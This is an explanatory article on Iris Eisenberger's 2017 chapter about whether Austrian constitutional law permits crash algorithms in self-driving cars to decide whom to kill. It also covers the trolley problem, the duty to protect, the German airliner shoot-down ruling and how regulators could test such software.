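# Iris Eisenberger on self-driving cars, the trolley problem and constitutional law

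## The 2017 book, its authors and the legal background

Iris Eisenberger is an Austrian scholar of public law. In 2017 she published a chapter on whether constitutional law allows the state to decide in advance, through rules for software, whom a self-driving car will kill when a death is unavoidable. The chapter appeared in *Autonomes Fahren und Recht* ("Autonomous Driving and Law"), an essay collection she edited with two other Austrian lawyers, Konrad Lachmayer and Georg Eisenberger.

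A dilemma situation is a rare case in which every manoeuvre open to a self-driving car will kill or gravely injure someone. For example, a child runs into a narrow street while a cyclist is coming the other way, and the car is too close to stop. The car's response depends on a part of its software called the crash algorithm. People decided how that software would work, or at least how to train it, long before the situation arose.

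### From the tram driver to the programmer

Philosophers know the underlying puzzle as the trolley problem. In a 1967 essay on abortion, the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another. Five men are working on the first track and one on the second, and anyone on the track he takes will die. Most people think he should steer towards the one. Foot compared him with a judge who can save five people from a mob by having an innocent man executed. Hardly anyone approves of that, although the numbers are the same. She argued that the driver will kill someone whichever way he steers, so he should kill as few as possible, while the judge would have to kill to help. Another philosopher, Judith Jarvis Thomson, later named the problem and gave the choice to a bystander at a switch, who kills only if he acts.

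German-speaking lawyers had their own, earlier version of the trolley problem. In 1951 the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel described a signalman who diverts a runaway goods train away from a full passenger train and onto a track where a few men are working. Schuster, a criminal lawyer at Würzburg, equates the two cases in lecture slides and gives the usual German answer that necessity cannot justify the signalman's act, because life, the highest value, is at stake on both sides.

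A human driver in a dilemma situation has perhaps a second to react. Under criminal law, Austrian and German courts can, within limits, excuse someone who did wrong under the pressure of an immediate danger, without approving of what he did. Programmers at a carmaker do not write code under that pressure. In *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2016), the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin start from the fact that someone has to choose the car's maxims beforehand. They examine a program that weighs potential victims against each other to minimise the number and severity of injuries. The difficulties they discuss include who should make the decision, whether the program turns its victims into instruments, and whether it raises the risk for particular groups.

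The scope of the choice changes too. A tram driver decides once, about the people in front of him. A crash algorithm governs every car that runs it, and the people it will one day affect are strangers to whoever wrote it. In that respect it is closer to a statute than to a swerve, which is why a constitutional lawyer has something to contribute. (The anonymity can also serve as an argument for counting lives, since nobody knows in advance on which side of the count he will fall.)

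Much of the German legal debate has been about whether the programmer commits a crime. In *Der Weichensteller 4.0* ("The Signalman 4.0", 2019), Wörner argued that existing criminal law can answer this without being adapted. Eisenberger addresses the prior question of which crash rules a parliament may write, and which rules written by carmakers it may tolerate. A parliament has to know this whether or not the programmer is criminally liable.

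### The conference and the book

The book began as a one-day conference on 4 May 2016 at the University of Natural Resources and Life Sciences in Vienna (BOKU), where Iris Eisenberger had taken over the Institute of Law that January. The programme, BOKU's *Autonomes Fahren & Recht* (2016), lists her talk last on the panel about the legal framework, after traffic law, liability, criminal law and data protection. The talk was called "Ethical Coding: Rechtliche Grundlagen und Grenzen" (legal foundations and limits). Her chapter in the book, whose title no longer mentions ethics, is "Das Trolley-Problem im Spannungsfeld autonomer Fahrzeuge: Lösungsstrategien grundrechtlich betrachtet", roughly "The trolley problem and autonomous vehicles: strategies for solving it, from the standpoint of fundamental rights".

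In the preface to *Autonomes Fahren und Recht*, dated 1 August 2017, Eisenberger, Lachmayer and Eisenberger (2017) present the volume as the result of the conference and thank the contributors for taking account of the past year's developments. Automated vehicles had by then been on Austrian roads for a year, but only in tests.

All three editors held chairs. Lachmayer was a professor of law at Sigmund Freud Private University in Vienna. Georg Eisenberger taught at the University of Graz and was a partner in a law firm. Austrian lawyers are hired up to 50,000 times a year over traffic accidents, and his chapter is about how self-driving cars will affect their incomes.

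Two of the three editors share a surname, and all three wrote on related subjects, so their chapters are easy to misattribute. They wrote the introduction together. Lachmayer alone wrote the chapter on the constitutional framework, which covers the division of powers between federation and provinces, democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights. He also wrote a chapter on the legal defects of the rules for test drives. Iris Eisenberger alone wrote the trolley chapter, on pages 91 to 107. She and the traffic planner Christian Joachim Gruber wrote a chapter on cars that learn to drive from data.

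The remaining chapters deal with transport planning, digital maps, civil liability, criminal law, data protection, and the law of Germany and the United States. The criminal law chapter, by Karin Bruckmüller and Stefan Schumann, touches on the same problem. Eisenberger, Lachmayer and Eisenberger write in their introduction, *Einleitung*, that according to this chapter, dilemma situations can largely be dealt with using the familiar concepts of colliding duties and excusing necessity. Wörner also trusts existing doctrine but disagrees about the collision, holding that duties to refrain from harm do not collide even when someone programs a self-driving car.

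The editors claim to be the first to examine the subject in depth for Austria. The publisher's sales sheet, Manz's *Autonomes Fahren und Recht* (2017), repeats the claim, though neither source is neutral. The claim is limited to in-depth treatment, since Austrian lawyers had already written on the subject. Two of the editors had co-written *Automatisiertes Fahren* (Eisenberger, Gruber and colleagues, 2016), a ten-page article published in the country's traffic-law journal the previous October. The book is longer and broader, covering topics from constitutional law to data protection in 242 pages.

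The engineering standard SAE J3016 grades vehicles by how much of the driving they take over. The book's editors call a vehicle automated up to level 4 and autonomous only at level 5, where it needs no human driver in any place or conditions. A robotaxi that drives with no one at the wheel but only within a fixed part of one city is at level 4, so it counts as automated. The distinction matters little for the trolley chapter, because Iris Eisenberger discusses dilemma situations for both kinds of vehicle.

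Eisenberger's chapter starts with the trolley problem, turns to its new practical use in self-driving cars, and then sorts possible crash rules into those based on persons, outcomes or procedure. The legal part has three headings, which translate as "What is required?", "What is forbidden?" and "What follows?". She rules out counting lives and most choices based on personal features, but leaves some room for rules based on conduct or chance. The account of her argument below relies on the editors' summary and the table of contents.

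### A line of work on law and technology

Eisenberger came to self-driving cars through a wider interest in how law deals with new technology. She studied law in Graz and Valladolid and political theory at the London School of Economics. Her employers have included the Austrian Parliament and the Constitutional Service of the Federal Chancellery. According to the University of Vienna's *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Iris Eisenberger, M.Sc. (LSE)* page, she left BOKU for a chair at Graz in 2020 and is now Professor of Innovation and Public Law in Vienna.

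The University of Graz's list of her publications up to 2019, the *Verzeichnis der Publikationen*, includes a 2011 article on the power of algorithms and an April 2012 newspaper piece in which she and Gruber asked to whom the friendly voice in your car is politically accountable. That question is close to the one from 2017, but it concerns a navigation system instead of a crash algorithm. Her monograph *Innovation im Recht* ("Innovation in Law") followed in 2016.

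Two of Eisenberger's early lectures bear on the chapter. The University of Vienna's *List of Lectures and Organised Events* records a 2009 talk at Harvard on how lawyers had reframed human dignity in the German and Austrian debates on stem cell research, and a September 2016 talk on chance in law. Later that month she lectured in Macau on ethical coding and autonomous cars. According to BOKU's notice of that lecture, two recent deaths, one in the United States and one in China, had drawn worldwide attention to self-driving cars.

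Eisenberger returned to the subject for some years. In October 2017 she spoke in Bergen on human rights and autonomous cars. A year later she gave a talk in Milan with Lachmayer, according to the German version of her University of Vienna lecture list, on machine learning and the state's obligations to protect. In October 2022, at the university of the German armed forces in Munich, she lectured on how the law should regulate "moral emergencies" caused by automated and autonomous vehicles. Since then she has turned to artificial intelligence in general. The University of Vienna research portal lists, for 2026, a commentary she co-wrote on several articles of the EU's AI Act, including Article 27, which obliges some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Her publications up to 2019 include no second article on dilemma situations, and the 2017 chapter still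 seems to be her fullest treatment of them.

### Where Austrian fundamental rights come from

Austria has no single bill of rights. When the republic adopted its Federal Constitutional Law in 1920, the political parties could not agree on a new catalogue of rights, so they kept the one in the Basic Law of 1867, which dates from the monarchy. Parts of the 1919 peace treaty of Saint-Germain also have constitutional rank, including a promise to protect the life and liberty of all inhabitants, whatever their birth, nationality, language, race or religion.

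The most important addition is the European Convention on Human Rights. Austria ratified it in 1958, and in 1964 parliament confirmed that it ranks as constitutional law. An Austrian statute that violates the Convention is therefore unconstitutional, and the Constitutional Court can strike it down. In Germany the Convention ranks only as an ordinary federal statute. Since a 2012 decision, the Austrian Constitutional Court has also applied rights from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights in cases governed by EU law, if those rights resemble Austrian constitutional rights in wording and precision.

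Human dignity has a different legal status in the two countries. Article 1 of the German Basic Law makes dignity inviolable and requires all state authority to respect and protect it, and not even a constitutional amendment may alter that principle. The Federal Constitutional Court explains dignity through the "object formula", under which the state may not treat a human being as a mere object. In 2006 the court relied partly on this formula to strike down a statute that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people on board.

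Austria has no general clause of this kind. A constitutional act of 1988 on personal liberty mentions dignity, but only for people under arrest or in detention. For everyone else, the courts protect dignity through other provisions. The main one is Article 3 of the Convention, the ban on torture and on inhuman or degrading treatment, which the Constitutional Court applies where officials show gross disregard for someone as a person. In 1993 the court went further and treated it as a general value principle of the legal order that no one may ever use a human being as a mere means. In 2020, when it struck down the blanket ban on assisting a suicide, it derived a right to die with dignity from the rights to life and private life and the equality principle.

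Austrian scholars disagree about whether all this gives individuals a right to dignity that they can enforce without relying on another right. In a case about a crash rule, a German court can begin with Article 1, while an Austrian challenger probably does better to name a written right, such as the right to life, and use dignity to interpret it. The result may well be the same, but the Austrian argument has more steps for an opponent to attack.

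### The duty to protect and the equality principle

Fundamental rights primarily restrain the state, and a carmaker is a private company. A constitutional ban on killing by officials would hardly apply to a manufacturer's crash algorithm. However, the state also has a constitutional duty to protect, which requires it to guard people's lives against dangers from private parties as well as from itself. In Austria, this duty is based on Article 2 of the Convention, which requires the law to protect everyone's right to life.

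The European Court of Human Rights has developed this duty in two directions. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), where a teacher obsessed with a pupil had shot the boy's father dead, the court held that the police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), where a methane explosion at a rubbish tip had killed 39 people living beside it, the court required states to have laws and authorities that effectively deter threats to life from dangerous activities. *Öneryıldız* fits crash algorithms better because nobody can name the person a car may one day hit when a ministry approves that type of car, so the state can protect that person only by general rules. In 2019, in *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v Romania*, the court confirmed that the duty extends to road safety.

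Under the equality principle, the law may treat people differently only for an objective reason. The principle binds parliament as well as judges and officials. For example, parliament may set a lower speed limit for lorries, because heavy vehicles need a longer distance to stop, but not for drivers who rent their homes, because renting does not affect how safely they drive. The Constitutional Court also interprets the principle to mean that a law may not treat very different cases alike without a reason.

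Article 7 of the Federal Constitutional Law grants equality before the law to citizens, which is a complication for road traffic because the pedestrian in front of the car may be a foreign tourist. A 1973 constitutional act against racial discrimination partly fills this gap, since the Constitutional Court derives from it a duty to treat foreigners equally with one another. EU law also protects citizens of other member states within its scope. The right to life under the Convention belongs to everyone, regardless of nationality.

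## What the state must regulate, and how it can check the cars

Iris Eisenberger answers "What is required?" by saying that the state must act. In their introduction to the 2017 book, Eisenberger, Lachmayer and Eisenberger report her finding that the state may not allow vehicle algorithms that can decide over life and death onto the market without a legal framework. She derives this from the duty to protect. On her view, a parliament that lets carmakers sell such cars without passing any rules about them fails in a constitutional duty.

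### From the right to life to a duty to regulate

The steps below are a reconstruction of the argument from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights and the Strasbourg case law to her conclusion.

In *Öneryıldız v Turkey*, the case about the rubbish tip, the European Court of Human Rights explained what the duty to protect requires when an activity is dangerous. The state needs rules for licensing, operating and supervising the activity, and the rules must oblige the people who run it to take practical precautions. The state also needs procedures for finding defects and mistakes. Since the duty extends to road safety, it covers self-driving cars in public traffic.

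Austria has long had rules of this kind for brakes, lights and tyres, to make sure that cars work properly. But in a dilemma situation, someone may die even though every part of the car is working properly, and rules against defects do not cover how the software determines who dies. If the state must regulate the dangers of cars in general, it can hardly leave out the one case in which the car's design determines who is killed. This step extends the general duty to crash algorithms, and it is the easiest step to attack.

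A government could reply that the Strasbourg court leaves states a wide choice of means, that type approval, product liability and criminal law already exist, and that dilemma situations are rare. It could add that, under *Osman*, the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. But a rule about crash algorithms is not much of a burden. The police in *Osman* would have had to predict what one obsessed man would do, whereas an authority can ask a manufacturer how its car will respond before approving it. The court does not seem to have ruled on a crash algorithm yet, so it is uncertain how strict it would be.

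The duty to protect is also an argument for letting the cars onto the road quickly. The transport planners Maria Juschten and Reinhard Hössinger, in another chapter of the book, cite estimates that self-driving cars could reduce accidents by 90 to 94 per cent, though they see a difficulty in the years when human drivers share the road with them. Around 400 people die on Austrian roads each year. Even if the cars achieved only a fraction of that reduction, keeping them off the road for years while parliament debated a rare dilemma would probably lead to more deaths than any crash rule could prevent. Under Eisenberger's finding, the cars can be sold only once there is a legal framework, but the framework can be short enough to avoid such a delay. Parliament might prescribe one crash rule, or it might forbid only the worst rules and leave the choice among the rest to the carmakers.

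Other lawyers have considered the same question. In *Tod durch Algorithmus* ("Death by Algorithm"), von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) tests crash algorithms against German fundamental rights, above all human dignity, then considers whether a statute is necessary and what it should contain. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) refers to an earlier article in which he, too, derived a need for regulation from Article 2.

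### Who has to decide

In his chapter on the constitutional framework, Konrad Lachmayer argues for regulation on different grounds, which would hold even if nobody's life were at risk. Under a heading that translates as "Law-making by private parties", he considers purely private programming of the cars a problem for democracy, because the algorithms steer behaviour.

An example from the chapter by Gruber and Eisenberger shows what he means. The Austrian courts have held that driving past something at 50 km/h with about 30 centimetres to spare is unlawful, and that 40 centimetres are enough at 5 km/h. For the speeds in between, the manufacturer has to choose the minimum distance. Gruber and Eisenberger expect the choice to depend on the programmers' experience and values, and on whether the company wants its cars to seem sporty or safe. The setting then applies wherever the manufacturer's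 cars drive, although voters have had no say in it.

Lachmayer suggests borrowing from the environmental impact assessment. In Austria, a company that wants to build a large power station has to submit a study of its effects, and the authority makes the study public. Anyone may comment. Neighbours and recognised environmental organisations can take part formally and challenge the decision in court. Applied to crash algorithms, this could mean that the manufacturer describes how its car will behave in dilemma situations, the public comments, and the authority has to give reasons for its decision. (These details are extrapolated from the environmental procedure. Lachmayer's own point is that some such review would tie the programming back to democratic control.)

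The analogy with power stations is limited, because a car model has no neighbours unless every road user counts as one. A carmaker can also obtain type approval in one EU country and sell the model in the others, so an Austrian hearing would cover few cars. An authority that assesses a power station applies statutory standards, such as noise limits. Public comments would achieve little if the authority had no standard for judging a crash algorithm, so a hearing could supplement a statute but not replace it. Finding the right legislature is also awkward in Austria because, as Lachmayer points out, self-driving cars fall partly under federal and partly under provincial powers. He would like uniform rules.

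If parliament acts only by authorising the transport minister to work out the details, the law may conflict with Article 18 of the Federal Constitutional Law. Article 18 allows authorities to act only on the basis of statutes, and the Constitutional Court has long required those statutes to be definite enough to guide what the authorities do. In their 2016 article, Iris Eisenberger, Gruber, Lachmayer and the lawyer Andreas Huber applied this test to a draft amendment of the Motor Vehicles Act. The draft allowed drivers to hand over certain tasks to automated systems, both in test drives and where a system had official approval. It left the minister to determine in which traffic situations, on which kinds of road, up to what speed and in which vehicles they could do so. It did not define "automated or connected driving systems". The four concluded that the provision was too brief and general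 to satisfy Article 18. The Constitutional Service of the Federal Chancellery had also objected to the vagueness and suggested specifying the requirements for tests.

The ministry intended to settle central questions such as liability and data protection in "codes of practice", which were to be private agreements between the ministry and each company that wanted to use the test infrastructure. A cyclist injured by a test car would not be a party to such an agreement and would have had no say in its terms. The four authors doubted that this approach was compatible with democratic principles and the rule of law. A year later, in his chapter on test drives, Lachmayer still held that the Austrian rules were not definite enough to satisfy Article 18. He accused the legislature of enacting isolated provisions almost by reflex.

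Eisenberger, Gruber and colleagues found a similar shift of responsibility at the international level. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who controls it. Since an amendment took effect in March 2016, automated systems comply with the convention if the driver can override them or switch them off, or if they meet the United Nations' technical regulations for vehicles. A new system therefore satisfies the convention automatically once experts adapt those regulations to it. Eisenberger and her colleagues object that this leaves economic, social and environmental questions to be decided at a purely technical level. Engineers who can determine how fast a car must be able to brake have no special competence to decide who should bear the risk when braking is not enough.

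The 2016 article discusses test drives and vehicle approval, not dilemma situations, but its objections apply even more strongly to them. If a statute is too vague a basis for deciding on which roads a car may drive itself, it is certainly too vague for deciding whom the car may hit. But Article 18 restrains only authorities, so it does not help if parliament authorises nobody and leaves the matter to the manufacturers. In that case, one needs the duty to protect.

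### Leaving it to the criminal courts

At the end of their article, Eisenberger, Gruber and colleagues say they prefer that a legislature develop a coherent system for automated vehicles as the technology advances, rather than pass minimal rules that permit the next technical step and let the courts deal with whatever goes wrong. But if Karin Bruckmüller and Stefan Schumann are right that familiar concepts of criminal law can largely deal with dilemma situations, minimal rules might be good enough for crash algorithms.

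One of these concepts is the conflict of duties. A lifeguard who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers does no wrong by letting the other drown. The other concept is excusing necessity. Section 10 of the Austrian Criminal Code excuses people who commit an offence to avert a serious and immediate harm from themselves or someone else. The excuse applies only if the harm they cause is not disproportionately greater than the harm they meant to avert, and if nobody could have expected a law-abiding person in their position to act differently.

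Liane Wörner, a criminal law professor at Konstanz, rejects both defences for programmers, though she writes about German law and is not replying to Bruckmüller and Schumann. In her example, five teenagers suddenly run in front of a self-driving car. Because of oncoming traffic, the car can avoid them only by swerving right, where it would kill a mother and her child. A court might excuse a human driver who swerved, but Wörner sees no room for excusing the programmer, who considered the case in advance, at a desk. She also sees no conflict of duties, since the programmer can respect everyone's right not to be killed by leaving out the command to swerve. The car then hits the five teenagers, which she calls unsatisfying but lawful.

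Her treatment of the conflict of duties is open to doubt because it assumes that the programmer merely allows the car to continue straight. This is plausible for a runaway goods train, but less so for a car that moves only as its software directs. Her argument about the desk is stronger, and it also works under Austria's more generous law. The German Criminal Code excuses only people who save themselves, their relatives or others close to them, so German lawyers need an unwritten excuse for someone who saves strangers. Section 10 of the Austrian code covers strangers too, but it still requires an immediate threat, and there is none when the programmer writes the software.

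Even a successful defence of necessity would not settle whether the software is acceptable, because an excuse does not make the act lawful. A ministry could hardly approve a car just because its programmers would probably escape conviction.

The court would also need a standard to apply. In a 2019 outline for his doctoral thesis, *Strafrecht und autonomes Fahren* ("Criminal Law and Autonomous Driving"), Jan Feldmann expected most cases in Austria to be about negligence, since one cannot assume that anybody intended the harm. This fits a car that overlooks a pedestrian better than it fits a crash algorithm, whose programmer may know that it will kill in certain situations. To find someone negligent, a court has to compare what they did with what a careful person would have done. Without a statute or official standard, it will look largely at what careful manufacturers usually do, so the industry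 will have set the standard by which it is judged. In his 2023 book of the same title, Feldmann discusses conflict of duties and the psychological pressure relevant to section 10, and also the state's positive duties.

Criminal courts are slow to provide guidance, too, because they have to wait for a death and a prosecution. In the meantime, manufacturers would have to rely on scholars who disagree. Wörner reports that her colleague Eric Hilgendorf would treat such deaths as a risk the law accepts for the sake of safer traffic, while Weigend would let the programmer choose either way. She rejects both views and thinks only the legislature could permit programmers to sacrifice a few people to save many. The German parliament has already failed once with a law of that kind, which concerned shooting down hijacked airliners. So even Wörner, who puts so much trust in the criminal law, has to ask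 what the constitution allows a parliament to enact.

### Reading the code and testing the car

A statute about crash algorithms can protect people only if an authority can check whether cars comply with it. Gruber and Eisenberger explain why the authority's ability to check depends on how the manufacturer built the software. They describe the technology of 2017, when most manufacturers still programmed their cars with rules.

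In rule-based software, people write down step by step what the car should do. If the sensors report a bend to the left, the car steers left. Many such instructions form a decision tree, and the same input always leads to the same response. An inspector can therefore read the code and check whether it contains, say, the right-of-way rules. Gruber and Eisenberger suggest that the law could oblige manufacturers to disclose their code to a testing body, and they note that Iris Eisenberger and Lachmayer make similar demands in their own chapters. But every improvement, such as taking a bend differently in the rain, adds branches to the tree, and the number of errors grows with the number of lines. Gruber and Eisenberger thought this method would fail in the long run.

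The alternative was deep learning. A neural network consists of many simple computing units in connected layers. Engineers feed it data from real drives, including what the cameras recorded and how the driver steered and braked, and a training program adjusts the strength of the connections until the network responds much as the drivers did. These strengths are stored as a very long list of numbers. An inspector who gets the list from the manufacturer can read every number and still not know what the car will do when a child runs into the road. After an accident, it may be impossible to find out why the car acted as it did, because the cause may be faulty data recorded years before.

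Trained networks make it harder to say what the state has to regulate. In rule-based software, the crash algorithm may be a passage of code that somebody wrote on purpose. In a trained network, the response to a dilemma can come from the same training as everything else the car does, and perhaps nobody chose it. Gruber and Eisenberger conclude that rules should cover the goals of the training, the people whose driving serves as a model, and the data. The network also learns bad habits from human drivers, so if they cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room, the car will too. Gruber and Eisenberger see some advantage in this, because it makes the cars more predictable for other people and keeps traffic moving.

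For safety, they propose combining the two methods. Programmers would write the most important traffic rules by hand, as a separate layer that can overrule the network in an emergency. For example, this layer could compare the speed the network has set with the speed limit and slow the car down if it is too fast. The idea is attractive for numerical rules, but a rule for dilemma situations would be harder to enforce this way. The layer would first have to recognise that the car is in a dilemma, and for that it would probably need a neural network to interpret the camera images.

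Gruber and Eisenberger also suggest a kind of driving licence for cars. A state body would admit a car to traffic after it completed a certain number of test scenarios or test kilometres without an accident, and would examine it again at regular intervals. If the car committed serious violations, it would have to stay off the road until an update solved the problem. In the scenario tests, examiners would compare what the car does with what it should do. Gruber and Eisenberger admit that this provides only partial safety, because no set of scenarios covers everything that happens on real roads.

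Distance driven is a particularly weak test for rare events. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is at least as safe as that, a manufacturer would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death (three divided by the death rate). Dilemmas are rarer still. The authors also want a car to repeat the full set of tests after every update of its driving software, which would be unworkable if it meant driving all those miles again. Simulation is more practical. An examiner could run the same simulated crash thousands of times, changing only one feature of the people in front of the car, and see whether the car's choice changes.

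Austria now requires some testing of this kind. Under the Automated Driving Regulation, as shown on gesetzefinden.at in May 2026, companies may use a test system on public roads only after sufficient testing in simulation and on private ground, in comparable situations and under varying conditions. Their application must state how many kilometres the system has driven, including virtual ones. At least one large manufacturer has moved in the direction Gruber and Eisenberger expected. In early 2024 Tesla gave customers a version of its driver-assistance software in which, according to the company, a single network trained on video replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. An inspector could therefore no longer determine how the car behaves in cities by reading that code.

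## Which crash rules the constitution forbids and which it may allow

After discussing whether the state must regulate crash algorithms, Iris Eisenberger considers the content of the rules and distinguishes three types. A person-oriented rule bases the decision on features of the people involved, such as status or wealth. An outcome-oriented rule bases it on a comparison of results, such as which option causes the fewest deaths. A process-oriented rule sets a procedure, such as a random draw, and leaves the result open.

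Eisenberger and colleagues summarise her results in their introduction to the 2017 book. Outcome-oriented rules are impermissible because they would inevitably require weighing human lives against each other. Personal criteria such as status or wealth would regularly fail the equality principle. Conduct-based criteria, such as whether someone obeyed the traffic rules, and process-oriented criteria, such as chance, could be compatible with fundamental rights in certain conflicts. The editors do not list these conflicts, and nothing in their summary suggests that the constitution requires either kind of criterion.

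Conduct appears in the results but is not one of the three types of rule, and the table of contents has no fourth heading for it. It probably belongs with the person-oriented rules, since crossing on red is a fact about a particular person, though one that the person chose. If so, her verdict is that the constitution forbids person-oriented rules based on who people are but might allow those based on what they did.

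### Status, age and a seat in the car

A rule based on wealth violates the equality principle because wealth has nothing to do with the danger. The word "regularly" leaves room for exceptions, and age is the most likely one, since many people would save a child before an old man. But von Ungern-Sternberg, who argues from human dignity in German law, rejects age too. An insurer may charge older customers more for life insurance because it is estimating a risk, not rating their lives. She argues that having more years left does not give anyone a stronger right to live, just as an 18-year-old gets no more votes than an 88-year-old despite having to live with the election result for much longer.

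Carmakers have a commercial reason to favour another group, their own customers. Suppose a lorry strays into the path of a self-driving car, which can save its passenger only by swerving into a pedestrian at the roadside. Some lawyers would let the car protect the passenger, because the law does not force people to sacrifice themselves. Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks this confuses the passenger with a driver. In her view, someone in a self-driving car is more like a passenger on a train, who makes no decision in the emergency and so needs no excuse for one. She concludes that the passenger has no priority when the choice is between one life and another. The equality principle seems to lead to the same result, since having paid for a seat is hardly an objective reason for favouring the passenger.

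Personal features can also influence the car's choice through its forecast of injuries. Von Ungern-Sternberg cites figures that a woman driver is 28 per cent more likely to die in a collision than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old three times as likely as a 20-year-old. Software that takes these differences into account will hit men and young people more often, but ignoring them would underestimate the danger to women and old people. She thinks the law may allow software to include them, because protecting life requires accurate forecasts. But the example shows that an outcome-oriented rule can treat people differently by sex and age even if its instructions mention only deaths.

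### Two pedestrians and a cyclist

The following example does not come from Eisenberger's chapter. Two pedestrians cross the road on red in front of a self-driving car. If the car stays in its lane, it will kill both. If it swerves, it will kill a cyclist who is riding lawfully beside it. The last column gives the risk of death for someone who is equally likely to be any of the three people.

| Crash rule | Who dies | Expected deaths | Risk per person |
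|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | The cyclist | 1 | 1/3 |
| Spare whoever obeyed the traffic rules | Both pedestrians | 2 | 2/3 |
| Toss a coin | Either side, with an even chance | 1.5 | 1/2 |

People who cared only about surviving, and did not know which of the three they would be, would choose the first rule, which Eisenberger excludes. The two rules she thinks could be permissible both lead to more deaths on average, so the ban on weighing lives needs a strong justification.

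The ban on weighing one life against another still allows some comparisons of outcomes. A car may hit a parked van to avoid a pedestrian, because that weighs property against life. A car that brakes as hard as it can isn't weighing lives against each other either. It is less clear how the ban applies to a car that must either kill one person or cripple two.

### The Aviation Security Act

The editors give no further reason for the ban in their summary. According to Kirchmair, Eisenberger relies especially on the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and holds that offsetting lives against each other would violate human dignity in Austria too. The best-known judicial argument of this kind comes from a German court.

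In January 2003 an armed man in a hijacked light aircraft circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed once he got his call. After this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act of January 2005. It allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances indicated that someone would use it to destroy human lives and nothing else could avert the danger. Only the defence minister or the minister's deputy in the government could give the order.

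Six people challenged this power, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared it void on two grounds. The federation had no authority to enact it, because the German Basic Law does not let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief. The power also violated the right to life in conjunction with human dignity where it affected innocent people on board.

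The dignity argument starts from the fact that the passengers and crew cannot escape or influence what happens to them. If the state shoots them down, the court reasoned, it treats them as mere objects in an operation to rescue others, and so denies them the value that every human being has as such. The court called the idea that people who board an aircraft accept the risk of being shot down "an entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the defence that the passengers would soon die anyway, saying that a life deserves the same protection however short it will be, and that nobody on the ground can reliably know that the passengers are doomed. The government could not rely on its duty to protect the people on the ground either, because it may fulfil that duty only by constitutional means.

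The court never asked how many people a shot would save, so lawyers read the judgment as a ban on weighing lives. It left open how the criminal law should treat someone who shot down an airliner anyway, and whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives if an attack threatened to destroy the state itself.

### From airliners to cars

Programmers who write a crash algorithm do not know whom it will kill, just as the German parliament did not know in 2005 who would be on board a hijacked airliner when it authorised shooting one down. The Federal Constitutional Court let the six complainants sue because they often flew, and struck down the power before anyone had used it. Anonymity alone therefore does not distinguish the two cases. They differ because a minister would have had to make a second decision about a particular aircraft with particular people in it, whereas people decide what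 a crash algorithm will do only once, without knowing whom it will affect.

A car crash also only might kill the people involved, whereas a missile kills practically everyone on board a plane. In an example from von Ungern-Sternberg, a car that swerves onto the pavement has an 85 per cent chance of injuring a pedestrian there and a 55 per cent chance of killing him. Suppose (she leaves this figure open) that each of three people in the road has a 20 per cent chance of dying if the car stays in its lane. Staying then leads to 0.6 expected deaths and swerving to 0.55. A rule that minimises expected deaths would make the car swerve, exposing the pedestrian to almost three times the risk that each of the others would have faced. Such a rule seems closer to ordinary traffic policy, which also distributes risks, than to an execution, but it still makes one person less safe in order to make others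 safer.

In other respects, the German court's reasoning applies at least as well to cars. The airline passengers probably had only minutes to live, whereas the cyclist would otherwise have survived. The court held that the state would be killing the passengers as a means to save others, even though their deaths were not themselves useful, since the air force would have shot down an empty aircraft just the same. The cyclist could therefore count as a means too, even though the car needs only the space he occupies.

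It matters more that most programmers work for private companies. The judgment forbids the state to kill and parliament to authorise killing. A statute that ordered every carmaker to minimise deaths would come close to authorising it. If a carmaker chose the same rule itself, a court would have to ask whether the state had neglected its duty to protect by tolerating the rule. The state has wide discretion in how it fulfils that duty. So the constitution might forbid parliament to prescribe a rule that the state may tolerate. The state should have less discretion, however, if a ministry knows how the crash algorithm works and approves the car anyway.

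An Austrian court would not be bound by the judgment, and human dignity has a weaker textual basis in Austria. It would also have to consider *Finogenov and Others v Russia* (2011), a European Court of Human Rights case about the siege of a Moscow theatre. Security forces had pumped in a narcotic gas before storming the building, and more than 120 hostages died. The court found that the badly organised rescue violated Article 2, but that the decision to use the gas did not. The gas was dangerous but left the hostages a high chance of survival. The ruling makes it harder to argue that Article 2 forbids every measure that endangers some innocent people to save others. However, the court did not approve a rule under which a car steers at someone who was in no danger. Eisenberger's ban is therefore defensible in Austria, but neither court has decided the point.

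### Would everyone be safer if cars counted lives?

Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks that German law permits crash algorithms that minimise deaths. She argues that a general rule should serve the interests of everyone it affects, and that these interests must be judged before the accident, when nobody knows whether they will be in the larger or the smaller group. A rule that minimises deaths therefore gives everyone a better chance of surviving, and treats no life as worth less than another. She takes this argument from Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, and adds that in other fields, too, the law considers the number of victims. Doctors at the scene of a disaster try to save as many people as they can, and the laws of war take the expected number of civilian deaths into account.

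The cyclist could answer that he is not equally likely to be any of the three people. If his chance of being the cyclist in such an accident is *p*, his risk of death is *p* when the car minimises deaths, 1 − *p* when it spares whoever obeyed the rules, and 1/2 when it tosses a coin. Minimising deaths is better for him than the coin only if *p* is below 1/2, and *p* may well be higher for a man who rides to work alone every day and rarely walks with others. Rules that minimise deaths shift risk from people who travel in groups to people who travel alone.

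A defender of counting lives could reply that self-driving cars will make even this cyclist safer than he is among human drivers. That may be true, but parliament has to compare one crash rule with another, not self-driving cars with human drivers. Von Ungern-Sternberg herself quotes the German Ethics Commission's condition that the programming must reduce every road user's risk to the same extent. Counting lives comes closest to meeting this condition when both groups are alike, such as five pedestrians on one side of a crossing and one on the other.

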